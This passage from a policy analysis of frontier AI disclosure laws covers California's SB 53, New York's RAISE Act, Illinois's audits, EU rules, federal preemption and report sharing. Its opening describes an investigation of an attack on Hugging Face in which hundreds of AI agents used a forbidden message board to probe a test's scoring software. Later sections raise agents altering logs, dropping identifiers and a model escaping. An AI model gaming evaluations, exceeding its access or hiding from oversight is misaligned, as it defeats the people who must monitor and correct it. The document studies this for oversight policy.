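The most detailed outside check of a frontier developer in 2026 was METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They needed OpenAI's permission to carry it out. Their findings, published about six weeks after the attack, showed that about 1,200 agents had found a message board they were not supposed to have and that about 700 of these joined the attack, Mission Local reports. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

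METR concluded that the agents' attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring software worked, though news reports generally described it as an attempt to steal the answers. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not necessarily have prevented it. Outsiders could not have worked out the aim from a short incident report, since doing so required reading what the agents wrote to each other.

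Just as important, the investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. The agents used the German website for 53 days, but only the last seven fell within that period. The period also excluded the warning signs that an OpenAI team saw in late May and the alert of 19 July, when OpenAI noticed the attack.

The researchers had also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers "did a good job" but had hardly covered the company's organisational failures. In his view, it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when.

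OpenAI may have had good reasons for some limits on the investigation. A narrow investigation is faster, and six weeks is a short time to reconstruct the behavior of hundreds of agents. A company facing possible lawsuits also has reason not to invite public judgment of its conduct. But the public needed to know both why the agents attacked and why nobody stopped them, and the researchers could address only the first.

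California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has also announced an investigation into the attack. The researchers' agreement with OpenAI doesn't bind him, and California law lets him subpoena documents and testimony. He could ask whether OpenAI followed its safety framework in May and July, and whether its public statements about its safeguards were accurate. He could also reconsider whether the attack was reportable. The Office of Emergency Services has said it was not, but SB 53 leaves penalties to the Attorney General and doesn't require him to accept that view.

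Members of Congress have had less success. They demanded key records from OpenAI, but "to little avail", according to Mission Local.

### Are companies complying with California's law?

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly committee chair, questioned at the August hearing whether "anyone is actually complying with SB 53", but she did not accuse any company of a specific violation.

The public documents give some reason to think that companies are at least trying to comply, but a published framework doesn't show whether staff follow it. Anthropic published a framework for California before the state's law took effect, and the large developers have continued to release long system cards. Crowell & Moring reports that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 that is meant to align with all three state laws.

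The best-known accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, and that the company had released the model without them.

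OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal by itself over a long period. Its tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. OpenAI also acknowledged that the wording of its framework was ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading is possible, but the company wrote the ambiguous text, chose the tests for autonomy and judged the results. If a court preferred the Midas Project's reading, the good-faith exception would not excuse the breach, because it covers only statements. A company could therefore break its framework without lying, but the allegation does not establish that OpenAI did.

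Compliance with the confidential duties is harder to judge. Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when SB 53 passed, so companies could have filed no reports in early 2026 and still have complied fully. The summaries of risks from internal use would be a better test, because large developers that assess those risks normally have to send a summary every three months. The Office of Emergency Services could publish which companies had filed on time without revealing the summaries' contents.

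### Trust but verify

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the governor's expert group, proposed "trust but verify". In a passage that Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes, the report states that "Transparency alone is insufficient" and points to tobacco companies that had distorted what the public knew about their products.

In their Carnegie study of November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Requiring companies to disclose evidence lets the government learn before it commits to stricter rules.

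The argument depends on public bodies checking that evidence, and SB 53 gives them few ways to do so. The Office of Emergency Services can review what it receives, but the law gives it no right to read a developer's logs, question its staff or test its models. If a company's evidence is wrong, lawmakers could spend several years learning from it and then write poor rules with more confidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept part of this criticism when they call for stronger evaluation. Their study is about how to implement the law, so it is not a neutral test of whether the approach works. Dean Ball, a member of the study's advisory group, has since joined OpenAI.

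Supporters of the Illinois law think its audits provide the missing check on disclosures. Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition said in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that the law "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure". That fairly describes the law's design, but the audits have not started, and a yearly compliance check is different from an investigation after something has gone wrong.

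EU rules don't require an outside investigation either, so in both places the developer can decide whether to invite one. GovAI recommends compulsory independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. A compulsory system could let the investigators set the dates and questions themselves. In the Hugging Face case, they could then have started in May and followed the evidence through to OpenAI's response.

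Investigators would also need developers to preserve evidence, and GovAI wants the law to specify which data they must keep. The state laws require developers to keep the unredacted text of published documents, but not incident logs. After the 2026 break-ins, the rule should probably also require developers to keep a copy of the logs that the agents cannot alter. Investigators could compare that copy with the victim's records, and any difference would be evidence of tampering.

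Another proposal is to make attribution more reliable, so that a victim can tell whose agent attacked it. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only when OpenAI recognised them as its own. Developers could give each agent a digital identifier that other companies can trace. An agent trying to hide might remove its identifier or use a stolen one, so developers would also need to keep records of the outside systems their agents contact.

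GovAI would also require developers to plan how to fix a failure, have someone check that they did so, and share the lessons across the industry. New York could move in this direction without a new law, because the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* allows the regulator to consider requiring more information after a critical safety incident. But this would not help with an event like the Hugging Face attack if New York, like California, decided it was not one.

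### Cost, independence and security

Cost is the weakest objection to outside checks on large developers. If an audit cost $5 million, a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold would spend about 1 per cent of its revenue on it, and a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.025 per cent. The time engineers spend answering auditors' questions may be a greater burden, especially if several states and the EU ask for the same evidence in different forms. Smaller developers would find this harder, which is a reason to limit compulsory investigations of them to serious incidents.

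Auditor independence is a more serious problem. Illinois bans payments that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to hire it again. An auditor that writes a harsh report in 2028 may lose the contract for 2029. The state could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors from an approved list, or by making companies change auditor every few years. Either rule might be difficult to apply at first because there are few qualified specialists. Many of them have also worked for the developers or hope to, and a ban on financial interests does not remove that conflict.

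Outside access also creates security risks, because an auditor's laptop could hold details of a model's safeguards or of a flaw that attackers could use. Illinois lets developers restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to work on the company's premises. These precautions make theft less likely, but they also make it harder for auditors to support a critical finding, because an auditor who disagrees with the company about a log needs a record of what it contained. To address this, the company could keep a sealed copy of everything the auditor examined, which a court or the Attorney General could open in a dispute.

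## Whether separate rules leave gaps in information

Much of what regulators and the public don't know about frontier AI is missing because the laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU all omit the same disclosure requirements. Differences between these laws matter mainly for confidential reports, which one authority may hold and another may never see. A single national law would help only if it required more disclosure than the states do now or gave more people access to the information disclosed.

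### Five gaps

Information about a test or an incident can go missing in five ways:

- no law covers the developer
- the law covers the developer, but no definition reaches the event
- the report stops at one authority
- the public never sees the report
- no one verifies the report

None of the four sets of rules covers a developer that trains its model with fewer than 10^25 operations, or one that stays below 10^26 and keeps the model off the EU market. More state laws with the same thresholds would not change this. Connecticut's new whistleblower rules for AI companies, for example, also use 10^26 operations and $500 million, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Differences between regimes can help. Because the EU's threshold is lower, a developer with European customers may have to report to the AI Office even if the state laws don't require it to report.

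The three states also use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so they all exclude the same events, such as a theft of weights that injures nobody. The EU's rules are broader, but they also exclude most near misses.

A report filed with one authority does not go to the others because the authorities are separate. No American state has a right to see the EU's more detailed Model Report, even when the developer is based in that state and the state's residents use the model.

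All four regimes keep information secret, although a requester in the EU is more likely to obtain part of a document. Merging the three states' agencies would not give the public more information than it gets now.

Verification differs across jurisdictions. California and New York have neither Illinois's audits nor the European Commission's power to test models. Anyone can read the published version of an Illinois audit report, but the Commission may leave its findings unpublished.

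### The patchwork argument

Opponents of separate state laws often call them a patchwork. They usually mean that the laws are expensive to follow, but the same complaint can be made about information:

1. The rules differ from one jurisdiction to the next.
2. Developers therefore produce different records for each.
3. Each authority sees only the records it receives, so no one sees the whole.

Commentators disagree about how much the rules differ. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, calls the New York law "another unique state standard" and points to its 72-hour deadline. Morrison Foerster describes the frameworks and transparency reports that California and New York require as identical. They nearly are, though New York asks for more detail. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* finds that the three states have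 together created a coherent regime that is surprisingly close to the EU's.

The state laws match on who is covered, what a catastrophic risk is and what a developer must publish, but they differ on deadlines, recipients, audits and protection for employees. California and Illinois bar their cities and counties from regulating frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that New York's law does not address local regulation, so the number of rules could grow within the state.

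The second premise is true of only a few documents. A developer can post one framework and one transparency report for all three states, and the states' incident forms contain the same four questions. The main exceptions are the Illinois audit report and the EU's Model Report. Each exists because one jurisdiction required more than the others, so making the rules uniform could eliminate these documents.

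The third premise depends on whether records are public. When Illinois requires a developer to post an audit report, officials in California and researchers in Germany can read it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with the EU's data-protection law. One jurisdiction's strict rules can therefore provide information that other jurisdictions don't require developers to disclose.

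That effect is much weaker for confidential reports. A company may use New York's 72-hour procedure in all its offices, but it gains little by sending California a report that only New York requires.

Suppose that in 2027 developers confirm six critical safety incidents and reasonably suspect four more that they never confirm. New York and Illinois should each receive ten reports, while California might receive only the six confirmed ones. If a national law used California's trigger and there were no state reporting alongside it, every authority would receive six reports. A national law with New York's trigger would produce ten. California could also learn of all ten under the present laws if New York shared its reports. But if the same developers also had 200 near misses that fell outside the definition of a critical safety incident, none of these arrangements would require them to report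 any.

The patchwork argument is therefore right about confidential reports and mostly wrong about public ones. The argument also omits a benefit of having several regulators, who can compare totals. If New York's yearly report listed ten incidents for 2027 and California's listed six, the states could ask why. The four extra cases might be unconfirmed suspicions, or a company might have failed to report to California. A single regulator would have no second total to alert it to the discrepancy. The comparison would be rough, because the New York law covers only models with a connection to the state and the agencies may group their figures differently.

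### The case for one national rule

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, says he does not want federal law to displace state law, known as preemption, for its own sake. "The real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" he told a panel in Washington on 1 December, according to Keith. He warned that states could define AI products differently and that some services might leave states where compliance became too hard. He also cited online-safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do it.

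These are real problems for companies in general, but they are weak examples for frontier disclosure because the three states use nearly the same definitions and spare smaller developers most of the work. CCIA's figures have a similar limitation. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by CCIA's chief economist that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but few deal with frontier models.

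Kevin Frazier argues in an essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's website that frontier developers cannot afford to train a different model for each state, whereas a farmer can build different pens for pigs sold in California. So if one state's law changes how a company trains its model, people everywhere get the changed model, including those who had no vote on the law.

This is a good argument against fifty different state rules on how to build a model, but a weaker one against a duty to disclose, because a company can file a report with New York without retraining its model. Disclosure could still affect the model indirectly. A developer must follow the safety framework it publishes for California, and the safeguards it promises there may also apply to its users in other states.

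The sponsors of the leading federal bill also want uniformity. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, says the bill would set one national standard for transparency, audits and reports of catastrophic risk "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations". The main advantage for information would be that a single federal office received every report. Companies would also have only one form and one deadline, so they should make fewer mistakes during an emergency.

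### The states' case

State politicians say they acted because Congress did not. When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president should pass something similar but that many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reports. Writing about New York's law, Governor Hochul said that "the federal government doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI", according to Route Fifty.

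Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, told the Washington panel that the states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments can guide Congress. A bipartisan House proposal in June 2026 would have allowed preemption of state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Fiefia objected to a freeze of that length because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who wrote to oppose it. They warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

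Some supporters of state regulation reject the word "patchwork". The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus*, a memo on state AI laws passed between 2023 and 2025, finds a growing consensus among states, which Congress could use as a template. That conclusion fits the three frontier laws well, although the memo covers AI laws of every kind.

But agreement among the state laws also weakens the claim that the states are laboratories, since an experiment needs some variation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed and that the more modest ones that passed mirror existing industry practice. This helps explain why the laws have the same gaps. Lawmakers could require frameworks and system cards with little resistance because companies already published them, but companies weren't already reporting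 every near miss to regulators.

The two sides are closer on frontier AI than on other AI issues. Fiefia wants states to keep control of subjects such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety, but would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, also accepts that a federal law could bring consistency. He wants Congress to find the best state protections and match them. The dispute is largely about whether states should be allowed to set stricter rules than a federal law.

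### When a federal report can replace a state one

Deemed compliance could reduce duplicate reports without removing state law. A state treats a developer that meets a designated federal standard as having met the state's own, provided the developer declares that it intends to rely on the federal standard. If the developer then breaks that standard, it also breaks the state law.

The table shows how much each state is willing to hand over.

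| Question | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which state duties can the federal standard replace? | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Potentially all duties in the Act |
| What must the federal standard contain? | Equivalent or stricter incident reporting | Equivalent or stricter incident reporting | Equivalent incident reporting, treatment of catastrophic risk and outside audits |
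| Does the state have to designate a standard that qualifies? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the state still get a copy of each incident report? | Not guaranteed | Yes | Not guaranteed |

The option to follow a federal standard instead of California's reporting rules could create the largest gap in information. California's statute, as published on Counsel Stack, does not require a qualifying federal standard to include any report to the state. If a developer used this option, the Office of Emergency Services could stop receiving its incident reports and would depend on a federal agency to pass them on. The office would also struggle to notice a missing report, because it would not know what the developer had sent to the federal agency. New York avoids this problem by requiring copies of the federal reports.

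Illinois sets the most demanding conditions for accepting a federal standard. The fourth condition in the Illinois General Assembly's text requires independent audits of both the developer's risk assessments and its incident reporting. Illinois's own audits do not directly check whether a company reported every incident, so a federal standard might have to go further than Illinois does.

However, Illinois would also waive more of its requirements if a federal standard qualifies. California and New York would keep their rules on published frameworks and internal-use summaries, whereas Illinois would treat the developer as complying with "this Act". None of the four conditions expressly requires the federal standard to mandate publication of a framework, transparency report or audit report. A developer could argue that a confidential federal audit is enough and stop publishing its Illinois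 audit. The state could reply that an audit no one outside government can read is not "substantially equivalent", but the clause would be clearer if it mentioned publication.

The states currently have few federal standards to designate, because Congress has not passed a reporting law for frontier AI. The planned federal rule on cyber incidents would be a poor substitute because it is meant to protect critical infrastructure from attacks, while the states want a standard that addresses catastrophic risk from AI models.

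None of the three states accepts a report to the AI Office in place of its own. A separate Illinois bill proposed a limited form of recognition. It would have let a developer satisfy the duty to have a safety protocol by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or by making an agreement with a federal agency. Recognising the EU's reports would spare companies some work, and Illinois could ask for a copy of the much fuller EU report. But the AI Office's confidentiality rules might then govern most of what an American state could learn.

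### Preemption by executive action

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied certain federal broadband grants to states with "onerous" AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to identify those laws, including any that might violate developers' right to free speech by forcing them to disclose information.

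The part most relevant to disclosure directs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider, after the Commerce Department has published its list, whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could reduce or increase what people know. If it required only a short public statement and displaced the states' rules, regulators would lose their incident reports. If it was as strict as New York's law, the states might even designate it, so that meeting it would count as complying with their own laws.

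The order cannot displace state law by itself. A federal agency needs authority from Congress to override a state, and the FCC's authority over communications probably does not extend to safety reports on AI models. EPIC's Butler argued within days that the president lacks the power to eliminate state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

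Federal officials have since relied mostly on pressure and argument:

- In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill on frontier developers.
- In March, it published a framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can override laws like Colorado's AI Act when the two conflict.
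- The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the Colorado law, but the state replaced it with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled.

Utah's bill shows that preemption can affect disclosure even when no law is preempted. The bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the letter. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, so another group of officials would have received reports. Probably little general safety information was lost, since the bill used the same computing threshold as California and the largest developers already owe reports there. The loss was greater for children's safety, because the bill also required a child protection plan for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. The three frontier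 laws do not require such a plan.

The administration had not challenged the California or New York law by July 2026. Wilson Sonsini thinks the Illinois law may be more exposed to a legal challenge because it requires yearly audits. This gives other states a reason not to require audits, which add the most new information but are also the feature most likely to be challenged in court.

### Bills in Congress

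Congress can preempt state law, and the breadth of the preemption clause matters a great deal. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Institute for Law & AI compares that moratorium with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". The moratorium was more like a ban on states regulating aeroplanes at all, because it would have covered almost any law regulating AI models or systems.

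The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, is narrower. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the section covers laws that states had already passed, but the sponsors' aim of a uniform standard suggests that they meant to displace those too.

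In return, the federal government would get stronger powers than any state has. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, licensed outside organisations would continually assess the largest developers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk, another tracker, puts the maximum penalty for most violations at $1 million a day. At that rate, a developer that failed to report an incident for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

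PolicyRisk also lists stolen model weights and loss of control among the events a developer would have to report. Its summary does not include the states' requirement that an injury occur, but the bill itself might. If it doesn't, the bill would cover some incidents that the state definitions miss, including a theft discovered before anyone has misused the model.

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of changes that would turn Section 9(b) into "floor preemption", meaning the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. The new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, according to Politico reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

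A federal floor would protect the information states already collect, but somebody would have to decide which state laws are "more protective". Suppose the federal law required reports of all serious incidents within 72 hours, and a state required reports only of deaths, but within 24 hours. The state law would have a stricter deadline but cover fewer incidents. It would be sensible to compare the laws duty by duty, so that the state could keep its shorter deadline for deaths while the federal law covered everything else. A court that compared whole laws might strike down the state's deadline because its definition of a reportable incident was too narrow.

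Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft of its own. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that it builds on a framework the company published in June, which would cover developers that train very large models and meet one of two financial tests:

- they earn more than $500 million a year from AI
- they spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research

The second test would cover the kind of research laboratory that the states' revenue threshold excludes. The draft would require covered developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and would have to report any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. No state places a comparable duty on outsiders, and even Illinois's auditors report to the developer.

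An evaluator who warned the government directly would make it harder for a company to keep a dangerous result to itself. Whether the warning would cover a serious weakness found months before anyone could exploit it depends on what counts as "imminent". The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic would itself be subject to the bill, so lawmakers have reason to check whether the national duties are at least as strong as the ones they would replace.

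Two other proposals are less developed or less favourable to the states. One Republican introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* in June, and the House sent it to its Committee on Energy and Commerce (LegiScan, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has drafted a bill that would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to the National Law Review. This could include all three states' requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports.

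Bills that do not pass by the start of January 2027 lapse with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, which improves the prospects for floor preemption. But they will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 they normally need to end debate, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. None of the three speakers on the December panel expected a comprehensive law within a year.

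A voluntary accord does little to fill the gap in the meantime. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so it doesn't displace the state laws or give regulators a right to any information. The public would still learn more if a company let its auditor publish the findings.

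### Passing reports between authorities

Authorities could share more under the laws they already have. The table shows whom each law lets them send incident reports to.

| Authority with the report | Recipients the law names | Can it send the report to another US state? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Unclear |
| New York | Other governmental entities | Yes |
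| Illinois | General Assembly, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Probably not |
| European Commission | National authorities in the EU; foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement | Only with such an arrangement |

California's law names the federal government but no other state. Its phrase "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means California's own, and Illinois capitalizes the S in "State agencies", as it usually does when referring to itself. New York's wording is much broader. The New York State Senate's text directs the regulator to consider factors such as the severity of the incident, the continuing risk and the need to coordinate with other agencies.

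If a developer reported an incident to New York after 72 hours, New York could forward the report to California the same day, up to 12 days before California's own deadline. California may not be able to forward reports to New York, but its law would let it send them to a federal agency, which could warn the other states if federal law allowed.

No state has to share a report. California and Illinois must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety before sharing one, so a cautious official could always find a reason to wait. A better rule would make sharing automatic when an incident poses a continuing danger, and leave other cases to officials' judgement.

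Public-records laws complicate sharing between states. When New York forwards a report to another authority, the report is exempt only from New York's own public-records law. California's exemption covers reports submitted under California's reporting rules. A report from New York might not qualify, so a journalist could ask California for a document that New York would refuse to release. California could probably withhold it under a more general exemption, but the doubt might discourage New York from sending the report. The states could remove that doubt by recognising each other's exemptions.

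The EU has a clearer way to share information with foreign authorities. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement and the exchange is necessary. California's Office of Emergency Services might count as such a regulator, although the article seems to be meant for national authorities. An arrangement would be especially useful to US states because the EU's final incident report includes the root cause, which their own forms do not cover.

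Shared reports are easier to combine if they use the same fields. In February 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. The OECD distinguishes an incident, in which an AI system leads to harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. Authorities that adopted both terms could count near misses separately from injuries. But the framework is voluntary, and a state report with four items would leave most of the fields blank.

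The United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which the US government announced in September 2026. The channel could help if a model escaped onto computers in both countries and each government needed to know whether the other had lost control of it. But the US government can pass on only what it knows, and no general law requires developers to tell it about dangerous behaviour by a model. If a developer reported an escape only to California, the Chinese government would receive the warning only if California chose to forward it and federal officials then chose to use the channel.
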